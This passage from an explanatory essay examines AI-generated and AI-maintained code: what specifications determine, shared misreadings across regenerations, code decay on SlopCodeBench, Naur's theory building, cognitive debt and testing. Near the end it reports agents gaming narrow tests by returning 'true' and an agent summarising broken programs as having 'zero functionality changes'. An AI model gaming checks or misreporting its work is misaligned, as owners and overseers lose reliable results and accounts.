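Without the sentence, both totals would be correct and the generator could produce either. The specification's general safeguards would not catch the difference, because in both columns the subtotal less the discount plus the tax equals the total, and the six other contracts also hold. A few sample orders could easily miss it too, since the two rules give different discounts for only one in forty subtotals between $1,000 and $5,000.

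*Measuring What a Specification Determines* (Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych, 2026) defines a specification *S* as determining a decision *δ* if all programs that conform to *S* resolve *δ* in the same way, so that *M*(*δ*) = *M*′(*δ*) for any two of them, *M* and *M*′. This includes conforming programs that no model would ever write. If the rounding sentence were missing and a model still used round-to-even a thousand times in a row, the specification would not have determined the rounding.

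A zero quantity is one point that Di Santi's specification leaves open. Another, which he notes in his prompt for writing the tests, is whether "us-ca", or "US-CA" with a space after it, counts as California. One conforming program might charge the tax and another might refuse the order. An extra sentence would settle this, but no specification can settle everything because, as Mitsui (2026) observes in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, a requirement that did would be the program itself.

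### Rebuilding changes inside a large codebase

Di Santi's two programs stand alone, and their specifications came first, whereas in most working software the code came first. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), a study from Meta, used 72 changes that developers had made to a company's shared codebase by conversing with a coding agent. For each change, a model read the conversation and the resulting code and wrote a specification of what the developer had wanted. A second agent, which saw neither the conversation nor the new code, then made the change again from that specification.

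Each attempt received a score of 3*t* + 2*c* + *a*, out of a maximum of 6. Here *t* is the share of the original session's tests that passed, *c* is the share of a list of behavioral conditions that the new code met, and *a* is 1 if a model judged the result faithful to the developer's intent and 0 otherwise. The 68 changes that received complete scores averaged 5.06. In 31 cases the score was below 6, so a model compared the failed attempt with the original code and rewrote the specification, and an agent tried again, up to three times. Counting the best attempt for each change raised the average to 5.74.

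Both figures are somewhat inflated. Keeping the best attempt cannot lower the average, and because scores vary between identical runs, scores for some changes would have improved without any rewriting. The tests were also lenient. For 58% of the changes, the original code already passed them, so an agent that did nothing would have scored well over a point on average. The behavioral conditions were much stricter, and the original code did not meet all of them for any change.

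A clear summary can omit requirements that the code must meet. In one case, a developer had rewritten a tool that deletes the leftover records of closed accounts, so that it first looked for records and then deleted only those it found. The developer's summary for reviewers explained this change well, but did not mention that the tool must count failed reads separately from failed deletes, or that it may skip an account only when two lists are both empty. An agent working from the summary treated the two kinds of failure alike and stopped when either list was empty. It also missed a change to the build settings, so its code did not compile. It passed neither of the two tests and met three of the twelve conditions, for a score of 0.5 (2 × 3/12). An agent working from the recovered specification scored 6.

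Developers' summaries averaged 4.23 over all the changes, so this case was unusually bad. It was also predictable, because people write such summaries for reviewers who can see the code. Facts that an implementer could not discover from the codebase, such as numeric codes and limits, are easy to leave out of a summary. The recovered specifications had a separate heading for them.

The agent could look up everything else. It started from the whole repository as it was before the change, including build settings, naming conventions and neighboring code. According to the prompt for writing specifications, the session's changes to test files were already there too. Paltenghi and Chandra regard this as a strength of the method, since a specification can be short if the agent finds the rest. But it seriously limits what the method can show about what a team may delete, because the specification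 and a large body of accumulated code together determined the change. A team that also regenerated the surrounding code would need another source for its conventions.

More detailed specifications fixed more. Versions of about 2,100 characters scored 4.81 on average, the standard ones of about 7,000 scored 5.06, and versions of about 11,800 scored 5.55. But the longest versions reproduced 63% of the distinctive names and values in the original code, and Paltenghi and Chandra attribute much of the gain to this copying. Such copying undermines the purpose of the exercise, because a specification that repeats the program is hardly easier to review than the program.

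### Regenerations that share a misreading

A request for a program that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text could mean the largest number of any kind or only the largest whole number. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the largest number of any kind every time they asked, although the intended answer was the largest whole number. Ten generated programs would all have agreed, so comparing them would not have revealed the mismatch.

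In one study, three models wrote ten programs for every exercise in three standard collections. All ten programs behaved alike and were wrong in at least 3% of exercises in one collection, 10% to 16% in the second and 18% to 32% in the third. When exercises in the second collection were deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate rose to between 23% and 55%. Programs also differed more on average with these versions, so disagreement is a useful sign that a specification has a gap, although agreement is only weak evidence that it has none.

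Some of these shared errors have nothing to do with ambiguity. The third collection consists of hard competition problems, and making their wording vaguer barely changed the rate, which suggests that the models often failed in the same way because the problems were too hard for them. The three models are also old. Newer ones may be better at guessing what an author meant, but they would still have to guess when the wording is ambiguous.

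Generating more programs helps only a little, because it tests only whether the model is consistent. By the same calculation as for the pricing programs, about 300 matching samples would show with 95% confidence that the model chooses a different reading less than 1% of the time. Richter and Papadakis put the price at $391 for 378 small exercises, about a dollar each, which is affordable for one function but expensive for a large system.

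The same pattern appeared in real code. Paltenghi and Chandra had agents make each change three times from the same specification. When two attempts both failed, their code was almost as similar as when both succeeded (0.86 versus 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1). They infer that a gap in a specification leads independent agents to the same wrong solution. Similar code can still contain different mistakes, so the similarity supports this inference only indirectly.

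Tests can miss a decision that the specification leaves open. Mitsui built 40 small tasks, each with one known open decision and two reference programs that resolve it differently. Three models wrote 600 test suites from the same requirements, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could distinguish the two references, so they would pass whichever way the decision went. Mitsui also asked a model to check the specification, tests and program for departures from what the user intended, and the model named the open decision in 4 of 30 reviews. When asked to look for ambiguities in the requirement alone, the model named the decision in all 30 reviews, among a median of seven points per review.

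Models make the same guesses largely because they have learned the same conventions. Grynets and colleagues had three models convert 75 pieces of database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, with and without a specification of eighteen documents. The models agreed on 83.1% of decisions without the specification and 83.8% with it. For example, they chose the same error codes every time in both conditions. Someone who measured agreement only with the specification would have wrongly attributed it to the specification.

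In the comparison with two models, the specification also raised the share of converted code that loaded without errors from 72.0% to 97.3%. But when the researchers compared the resulting data with a running Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks matched both with and without the specification. With the specification, there were fewer wrong values but more missing tables or other objects, which are easier to notice.

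A generator may not follow a decision even when the specification states it. Grynets and colleagues put one rule about text fields, worded identically, in different places in a document. Without the rule, 19% of the relevant fields happened to comply with it. Compliance was 23% when the rule was in a paragraph at the end, 42% when it was in the document's main table, and 34% when it was in both. One of the two models accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the other mostly failed to follow the rule wherever it appeared. Formally, the specification determined this decision in all three cases, because a program that broke the rule did not conform to it. Most of the output still broke the rule, which only a check would reveal.

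A second model from a different company is a better critic than a second run of the first model. Mitsui cites a study called Orchid in which two programs generated from deliberately ambiguous requirements behaved differently on 28% of inputs when they came from one model and on 57% when they came from different models. But the three models in the database experiment came from three companies and agreed on most things without any specification, so a second model will miss any assumption the whole industry shares.

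### Variation between identical runs

Other choices vary a great deal. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same web application, a shared board where teams post and discuss notes, 90 times from one detailed specification. Seven Claude Opus 4.6 runs with identical settings produced between 10 and 17 source files and between 41 and 626 lines of styling code. A human evaluator scored them from 38 to 42 out of 42 for function, and neither the size nor the structure of the code predicted the score.

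Most of this variation is harmless if nobody reads or edits the code. It would matter for an accumulating program, since the next editor has to navigate whichever structure the first run produced. Some of the variation also affects users. Across the conditions Mehta tested, one run lost stored data when the application restarted, and 44% of runs failed on the first attempt to install and run the application in a container, a standard package for moving software between machines.

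The specification did not describe how the board should look. All 45 Claude Code runs without a design instruction scored exactly 3 out of 5 for appearance, and adding one paragraph of instructions to make the interface polished raised the average to 4.7. The models could produce a more attractive page, but without that paragraph they produced a plain one every time, which resembles the shared misreadings.

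Engineers used to make a model's output more repeatable by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Mehta reports that several vendors have since fixed this setting or advise against changing it. Having the model reason for longer worked better. With Claude Opus 4.7, it raised the number of runs that were fully correct on the first attempt from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18, and cost 9% to 29% more.

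Variation also makes it hard to tell whether a better specification has helped. Grynets and colleagues repeated their comparison three times on 25 pieces of code without changing anything. The measured effect of the specification on agreement changed by a median of 14.4 percentage points between repeats. They withdrew several earlier findings because the effects were smaller than this noise, but kept the finding that clean loading improved. A team that edits its specification, regenerates the program once and sees a better result therefore has little evidence that the edit caused the improvement.

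### Behavior that nobody promised

Opponents of routine regeneration fear losing lessons nobody wrote down, such as the retry safeguard Treude imagined. The essay *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* gives the hypothetical example of a developer who spends a week guiding an agent toward exactly the right behavior. Six months later, another agent rewrites the code from scratch and discards that work.

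The essay also cites Hyrum's Law, which covers cases like the website that sent a quantity of zero. Once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, regardless of what is documented. The essay says that surprisingly few users can be enough, and its examples of such behaviors include a program's speed and the order of items in its output.

The pricing program returns four labeled amounts: subtotal, discount, tax and total. Its specification does not require that order, and the format it uses attaches no meaning to order. Suppose a colleague in the warehouse writes a script that ignores the labels and takes the first number as the subtotal. If a regenerated program lists the amounts alphabetically, the discount comes first, and the script takes $60 as the subtotal of the $1,200 order. The new program conforms to the specification and passes an oracle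 that reads the labels. The colleague is arguably at fault, but the shop still has a wrong subtotal.

Regular regeneration may not stop callers from depending on behavior the specification leaves open, because the evidence on shared guesses suggests that this behavior can stay the same each time. If a model lists the amounts in the same order at every regeneration, callers have months to start relying on that order. The order may then change when the team switches to a different model, and many such dependencies could break on the same day.

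*Dude, Where's My Code?* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents generated the same software 46 times in six weeks, apparently without losing anything. The software was a collection of about fifty standard Unix commands, such as *sort* and *grep*, written in the language Go. The author deleted almost all of the 320,000 lines the agents produced. Each version had to behave like GNU coreutils, the widely used free implementation of these commands, and the author reports that every version did.

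GNU coreutils has accumulated corrections for decades, and its code retains the lessons behind them. The project that used it as a reference could discard its own versions because other people were maintaining a good one. The author concedes that most projects have no such reference.

### Durable evaluations and recorded choices

A team with no older program to copy has to write down what it would otherwise lose. The Phoenix Architecture's *Evaluations Are the Real Codebase* (2025) recommends durable evaluations, checks that can run against any implementation because they test only behavior visible from outside. A test that calls an internal function isn't durable, since the next program may not have that function. A simple check is whether the test would still work if somebody rewrote the program in another language.

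Many durable evaluations state a general property, for example that a balance never goes negative or that sorting a sorted list changes nothing. These properties are powerful because a computer can check them on thousands of random inputs, but they can also be too general. The pricing contracts are general properties, and both columns of the rounding table satisfy all of them. Distinguishing the columns requires checking a specific order against the total somebody chose for it.

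Mitsui calls such a record a decision pin. It contains the open point, an input for which the possible answers give different results, and the result that a person chose. To make one, a model first lists the points that a requirement leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only there and runs both on the input to confirm that their results differ. A person then picks one of the two results. For a program that calculates the volume of a sphere, a radius of 3.5 gives the same result however the program treats negative numbers. A radius of −2 produces either an error message or a volume of −33.51, and most people will know which they want.

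With each of two models, this method found an input that separated the reference programs in 37 of the 40 tasks, though a few of these inputs were unusable or separated the programs for the wrong reason. When Mitsui put the pins before the requirement, all 210 programs the models wrote gave the recorded result. Because the models had seen the answer, this shows that they followed the pins more than that they understood the rule. On inputs the pin did not mention, a plain sentence stating the rule's scope worked as well as the pin. The pin's advantage is that it can also be used to test the finished program.

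A pin rules out only programs that give a different output for its input. For the pricing program, the $1,234.50 order and its total of 125,781 cents would rule out rounding halves up, but not rounding halves down, which gives the same total. An order of $1,234.30 separates those two rules, with totals of 125,759 and 125,760 cents. It therefore takes two pins to fix a rounding rule that fits in one short sentence, which is a good reason to keep the sentence as well.

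Pins can also expose conflicts between rules. One of Mitsui's tasks was to calculate octagonal numbers, a sequence with a simple formula. The recorded choice was to accept decimals, so an input of 3.5 gives 29.75, but another rule required the models to reject invalid input. Given all twelve rules, both models treated 3.5 as invalid and returned an error. Mitsui asked each model five times to compare the texts of the rules, and neither identified the conflict, but running the recorded input revealed it immediately.

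People have to do most of the work all this takes. The Phoenix Architecture states that durable evaluations are harder to write than the code they check, because somebody must know the business well enough to state rules that nobody has stated before. Bartz-Beielstein's records were longer than the code they described. Mitsui did not measure how long people take to choose between results, or how much work it takes to keep pins current as decisions change. If a one-sentence requirement raises seven possible ambiguities, a specification with a hundred requirements could raise several hundred, and somebody would have to decide which of them are worth resolving.

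A team also can't list how callers it doesn't know about use its program. The Phoenix Architecture therefore recommends continuous monitoring as well, of error rates, response times and business figures such as revenue per transaction. Monitoring would probably show if the new pricing program doubled the shop's computing bill. It would be less likely to reveal one misread number in the warehouse, and it works only after the new program is in use.

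The shop could catch more by running last month's real orders through the old and new programs before switching, and comparing the exact output instead of only the labeled amounts. The change in order would then appear on every line. Somebody would still have to decide, for each kind of difference, whether to add a requirement to the specification or warn the callers. The old program would show what people may rely on, but the new one wouldn't have to match it. The shop could make this comparison only if it had kept the old program, which is a reason not to delete a regenerated program as soon as its replacement passes.

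## What repeated modification does to code and to the people responsible for it

An agent that edits the existing pricing program has to work out what the code does and why, while a generator that writes the program from scratch only has to read the specification, which the agent must read too. If the agent misunderstands the code, its error becomes part of the program that the next editor has to work with.

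Suppose the program raises an error when an order comes from an unknown jurisdiction, and no test covers this. An agent told to tidy the tax table makes the lookup return a rate of zero instead. A month later, a second agent is asked to make invoices state when a sale is tax-exempt, and it treats a zero rate as an exemption. A third agent adds code that totals the exempt sales for the accountant. The second and third edits are sensible given the code they started from. But an order with a mistyped jurisdiction now goes out untaxed, and both the invoice and the accounts record it as exempt. Whoever finds the fault has to recheck all three changes. A regenerated program could contain the same fault, but the next version would be generated from a specification that still requires the program to refuse the order.

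If each edit has a probability *q* of introducing no misreading, and nobody repairs the old ones, a program is free of them after *n* edits with probability *q*ⁿ. For *q* = 0.98 and 40 edits, that is about 45%. This estimate is crude because edits are not independent and later editors find some earlier mistakes. Errors from regeneration don't build on one another, but each regeneration exposes the whole program to error, while an edit may touch five lines.

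Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agents have more trouble changing code written by an agent than code written by people. They took 1,377 real changes to shared programs, emptied some of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the program's existing tests, so those tests could not distinguish the agent's version from the original developers' version. The same model then attempted the next real change on both versions. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task collection, the model succeeded less often on the agent's version. The largest drop in success rate was from 45.2% on the developers' version to 32.0% on the agent's.

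A change in how the inherited code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted which version would cause the failure, and it raised the odds that only the human version would work by a factor of 1.83. The usual measures of the code's complexity did not predict this. Typical changes were an extra check that rejected some inputs and a default value, like the zero tax rate, where the original raised an error. These changes usually survived the second edit, but a judging model could trace the failing test to one of them in only about a fifth of the cases examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are now old, and each tried each task once.

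### SlopCodeBench

Two steps are too few to show a trend. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs through three to eight steps, or checkpoints, in each of 36 problems, for a total of 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for fixed text or simple patterns. The tool must also search JavaScript and C++ at the second checkpoint, match the structure of code as well as its wording at the third, and handle Go, Rust and Java by the fifth. An agent that starts by writing Python-specific rules throughout the program has a lot to undo later.

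At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the files it left behind, but not the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent must choose the internal design. The agent never sees the tests. Under the strict standard, it solves a checkpoint if its program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. Because an early mistake can therefore cause failures at every later checkpoint, Orlanski and colleagues also report how often programs passed all the tests new to a checkpoint ("isolated") and how often they passed all the tests of behavior that the specification stated explicitly ("core").

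They measured the code itself in two ways. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's complexity in functions that are already complicated. Each function *f* has a mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where SLOC is its number of lines of source code and CC is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it, which is roughly one more than the number of decisions it contains. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose complexity exceeds 10:

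Erosion = (sum of mass(*f*) over functions with CC(*f*) > 10) ÷ (sum of mass(*f*) over all functions).

A hypothetical version of the pricing program has four functions. The main one has a complexity of 9 and 49 lines, so its mass is 9 × √49 = 63. The discount, tax and rounding functions have masses of 12, 16 and 4. No function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is zero. An agent then adds store credit by putting three more decisions and 15 more lines into the main function. Its mass becomes 12 × √64 = 96, and erosion rises to 96 ÷ (96 + 12 + 16 + 4) = 0.75. The jump is this large because the program is small and has only one function near the cutoff, whereas erosion changes more gradually in larger programs.

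Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = |flagged lines ∪ duplicated lines| ÷ all lines.

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as variables used only once. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged, duplicated or both. For example, a 100-line program with 25 flagged lines and 15 duplicated lines, 10 of which are also flagged, has a verbosity of (25 + 15 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.30.

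Orlanski and colleagues tested fifteen models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026. None solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, solved 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%) under the strict standard. The lower part of this table shows results for several later models that were on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, by late November 2026.

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
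|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.5% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra leads GPT 5.5 by three checkpoints. That is very little progress for models that improved so much elsewhere, though the strict standard exaggerates the failure. Most of these programs did what the specification explicitly asked at about seven in ten checkpoints, but failed on cases the agent had to infer or on something that had worked before.

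In the original fifteen-model study, erosion rose between the first and last checkpoint in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 highly complex functions and ended with 23.7, while the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. Opus 4.7's work on a resource manager called forge is an example. The program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the last, the agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that handled seven options, each with the same pair of branches, and had never moved the repeated steps into a separate function.

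### Agents and human programmers compared

Human-written programs also decay, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, at up to 30 points in each project's history. The projects' latest versions averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, and verbosity rose in 68%, which is not far below the agents' figure for verbosity.

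The agents' code also appeared to decay much faster, although this comparison needs caution. Its erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, while the median human project's rose by 0.005 per sampled step.

 

The two kinds of step differ, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a young program, while the gap between two sampled points in a human project may be a day's work or a year's. The human projects are also ones that somebody thought worth maintaining. The researchers based the verbosity rules partly on wasteful code they had seen agents produce.

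Instructions greatly changed the level of both measures. One prompt told the agent to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and long chains of conditions. With it, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, lower than that of the average human project, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The share of checkpoints it solved under the strict standard also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A second prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, improved GPT 5.5's code less and lowered its strict score slightly more, to 8.2%. Neither prompt did much to slow the decline in quality, which still averaged about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT 5.4 with the first prompt finished with better code than it started with.

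GPT-6 Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the human average even without such a prompt, but the figures may not be strictly comparable because Snorkel AI now lists more rules than the original study used. The leaderboard gives averages over all checkpoints, not the change from first to last, so it can't show whether newer models' code still decays at the old rate.

It is also unclear how much the decay harms the next edit. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between erosion and the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint. Erosion predicted the next checkpoint's cost slightly better (0.167), but the number of lines of code predicted both better than erosion did. A program can evidently become much uglier without becoming much harder for an agent to extend, though the harm to the people responsible for it may be greater.

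### Naur's second team

Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers mainly produce a theory, in the sense of a usable understanding of the program, and that the program's text is a by-product. Someone who has this theory can explain how the program's parts correspond to the business it serves, justify why each part is the way it is, and respond well to a request for a change. The last ability matters most to his argument, because a good change depends on seeing which existing part of the program the new demand resembles, and Naur thought no set of written rules could capture such resemblances. If he was right, no documentation can fully replace the people who have the theory.

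His main example is a compiler written by one group. A second group wanted to extend the language slightly and run the compiler on another computer. The first group gave it the full annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. The second group's programmers were capable and motivated, yet in several major proposals they ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. They instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of the first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

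Other programmers later maintained the compiler without that advice. About ten years on, its original structure was still visible, but many additions had made that structure useless. The forge program deteriorated in a similar way over eight checkpoints, when an agent discarded a library that already did the job and wrote many branches by hand instead.

This is a single case with no comparison group, reported by someone arguing for a thesis. A better guide to the documents might have prevented some of the second group's mistakes. But the case is evidence against assuming that a legible text is enough, because the second group had both a legible text and reasons for the design, and still misjudged how to extend it.

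Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that a new team can't rebuild the theory from documents alone. He preferred that the new team discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. AI makes this advice much easier to follow by regenerating the program. But Naur expected the new team to form its own theory while writing the new program, which people won't do if they only press a button.

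### Cognitive debt

Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts in code that make later changes slower and riskier. In a 2026 essay, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey applies Naur's argument to teams that work with AI and describes a "cognitive debt" that builds up in developers' minds rather than in the code. Her follow-up essay defines it as the accumulated gap between a system's changing structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why the system works and how it can change. By this definition, a team can have a lot of cognitive debt even if every line of its code is clear.

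Her example comes from an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software over a semester. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey discussed the problem with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together.

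The diagnosis is plausible, but the code may also have been messy, and a conversation can't separate the two causes. Storey also doesn't say how much of the code AI had written. Teams stopped understanding their own programs long before AI could write code, so the example illustrates the debt better than it shows that AI increases it.

Some engineers replied that clear specifications, careful reviews and good documentation prevent this debt, so it is merely a failure of discipline. Storey agrees in principle, but answers that AI has changed the incentives, because it lets a program's structure change faster than a team can form a stable understanding of it, and even a disciplined team now has to hold itself back. She adds that documents don't help unless people keep using them, which is close to what happened to Naur's second group.

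Nobody has yet established how to measure cognitive debt, which practices reduce it, or how it grows in large organizations. Storey uses the term for something a team lacks, while other researchers use it for a decline in an individual's skills or mental effort, and a company could have either problem without the other.

### How well people understand code that AI helped them write

The best direct evidence concerns individuals and small programs. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one short Java program on their own and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, the participants only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in each participant's two programs and in an unfamiliar solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

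| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Unfamiliar | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. Memory explains part of this. Participants said they recognized 59% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code.

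The AI also saved them about ten minutes of programming on average, while searching its code for errors took only half a minute longer. Using it is worthwhile for a single short task, even with the missed errors. It may be less worthwhile in a large program, where several people need a shared understanding of the code and return to it months later.

The AI was a fairly weak model, Qwen3-32B, which in trials never solved one of the tasks at the first attempt, so participants often had to correct its work. A stronger model would give people less to correct and perhaps less reason to learn the code. Using AI did not lead participants to check their programs noticeably more. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self."

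In the tic-tac-toe experiment, Balepur and colleagues found that beginners with a coding agent submitted programs as accurate as those of more skilled students, but understood them less. A manager could not have told from the finished programs alone which students could maintain them. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by sending the next request. However, the students who reviewed each file also knew more to begin with, and the groups had only six or seven members, so reviewing may not explain the difference.

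Unlike those two experiments, the preregistered study in *Echoes of AI* (2025) asked new people to take over the code. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reports that the study involved 151 professional developers and that those with AI finished the first phase in about 31% less time. In the second phase, different developers extended the resulting programs without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original author had used AI.

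This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI assistance by itself makes code hard to maintain. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) accepts the result as counter-evidence and suggests that AI does harm only where it replaces disciplined engineering. The experiment did not vary discipline, so it can't confirm this suggestion, though it could still be true. The assistants' users also still did much of the programming, and the experiment covered only one round of changes. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) concludes that the long-term effects of AI-written code on maintenance are still poorly understood, because most studies examine the code at a single moment.

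### Whether the AI can look after its own code

All of this may seem irrelevant if people no longer need to understand the code. The AI that wrote a program is always available, can read thousands of lines in minutes, and can explain or change whatever the program's owner asks about. The code then only has to be legible to AI models, so some rules of good style may lose their purpose. For example, duplicated code is dangerous because a programmer may correct one copy and miss the others, but a model that reliably found every copy could correct them all.

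Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested whether code that is hard for people is also hard for AI models. They scored 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions with CodeHealth, a measure of how difficult code is for people to follow. They then had AI models tidy each program, without asking them to change what it did, and used the competitions' tests to check whether it still worked.

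All five mid-sized models broke confusing programs more often than clear ones. Qwen, the most reliable of them, broke 28% of the confusing programs and 19% of the clear ones. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 16% and 13%, and Claude Code, an agent that runs on the same model, broke 5% and 4%. Neither Claude difference was statistically significant, but those tests used only 1,000 programs and could have missed a modest effect. CodeScene, where two of the researchers work, makes CodeHealth, so it had no commercial incentive to find that CodeHealth matters less to better models.

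This supports part of the objection. Strong models seem to cope well with code that people find confusing, which fits the finding that erosion barely predicted an agent's next failure. But this doesn't show that they can maintain their own programs. On SlopCodeBench, even the best later models passed all the new tests at fewer than a third of checkpoints. The agents that Patel and colleagues studied had more trouble with agents' code than with people's, apparently in part because agents' code behaved differently in ways nobody had recorded, and not because it was more complex.

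Having a model clean up the code is not a reliable fix either. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined 403 changes agents made to improve readability and found that the changes often increased complexity and lowered measured maintainability.

The objection also assumes that the AI that wrote the code still has the context it had then. A new session of the same model usually has only the files to work from, as in SlopCodeBench, and the owner may have switched to another model. Either model is in the position of Naur's second group, with the text and the documents but without the first group to advise it. It reads much faster than those programmers did and may well reconstruct more. But while it can easily produce a plausible reason for a decision, it can't recover the actual reason if nobody wrote it down.

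Somebody then has to notice when the explanation is wrong. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, Claude Code broke 45 of the 1,000 programs, while some of its summaries reported "zero functionality changes." The researchers detected the broken programs because every program came with tests that the agent had not written, whereas an owner without such tests would have had only the summary to rely on.

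People can also ask for an explanation of code and still not understand it. Among the students with a coding agent in the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six who asked it to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension score, 64%. Those who phrased their requests in programming terms averaged 74%. Six students are too few to show that explanations do harm, and they may have asked because they were already confused.

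Even an accurate explanation can leave the fault uncorrected. Suppose the shop's owner asks a model why an order from a mistyped jurisdiction carried no tax. The model reads the code and answers that the order's tax rate was zero, which the program treats as an exemption. This is true, and the invoice and accounts confirm it. The owner will see the mistake only if she knows, or can look up, that the program was supposed to refuse the order.

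## What tests and proofs establish

The owner would not have to recognize a misleading explanation if a check outside the model had already caught the untaxed order. Checks can cover anything from one input to every possible input. They also differ in what they compare the program with, and a check that covers every input can still compare it with the wrong requirement.

### Examples, properties and runtime checks

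An example test pairs one input with its expected output. One such test checks that the shop's program charges $1,222.65 for two $600 items sold in California. Strictly, a pass shows only that the program handles that order correctly, not that it would handle an order for $1,201 correctly. A program that charged $1,222.65 for every order would also pass. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes agents at the security software company StrongDM taking this kind of shortcut when given narrow tests, by writing code that simply returned "true."

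Examples also help with validation, as Mitsui's decision pins do. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single copy of each number and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. The person making the request can settle which reading they meant by choosing one of the two lists.

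Property-based testing checks general rules, such as the pricing contracts, on many generated inputs, so nobody has to work out the right total in advance. Random inputs find common faults quickly but easily miss rare ones. If a program mishandles one order in a million, 1,000 random orders will reveal this with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

Testers therefore add inputs near the boundaries, such as an order for exactly $1,000.

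Runtime checks apply similar rules to every real order as the program handles it. A rule that each order's jurisdiction must appear in the tax table would have stopped the first mistyped order. But somebody would have had to think of that rule and decide what the program should do when an order breaks it.

### What it takes to specify sorting

Suppose the shop wants its orders listed from the smallest total to the largest. The obvious property to require is that the output is in order:

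for all positions *i* < *j*, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

An empty list satisfies this, because it contains no two orders in the wrong sequence. A program that always returned an empty list would pass a million random tests of the property, and would be very easy to prove correct. Adding requirements rules out more of the wrong answers. For the totals 60, 20 and 60:

| Requirement | A wrong list of totals that satisfies it |
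|---|---|
| The output is in order | The empty list |
| It also contains the same values as the input | 20, 60 |
| It also contains each value as many times as the input does | None |

The last version of the specification allows only 20, 60, 60, but the shop may still care which of the two $60 orders comes first. If Ana placed hers before Ben placed his, and the warehouse ships in list order, the specification should also require a stable sort, which keeps equal items in their original sequence.

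These requirements also don't limit how long sorting may take. A program could meet them by trying every arrangement of the orders until it found a sorted one. Twenty orders have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion per second the search could last 77 years. Tests on short lists would not reveal this. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write formal specifications and programs for about 3,000 programming exercises. A judging model rejected 19.6% of the programs that passed every test, on the grounds that they might never finish or would run too slowly.

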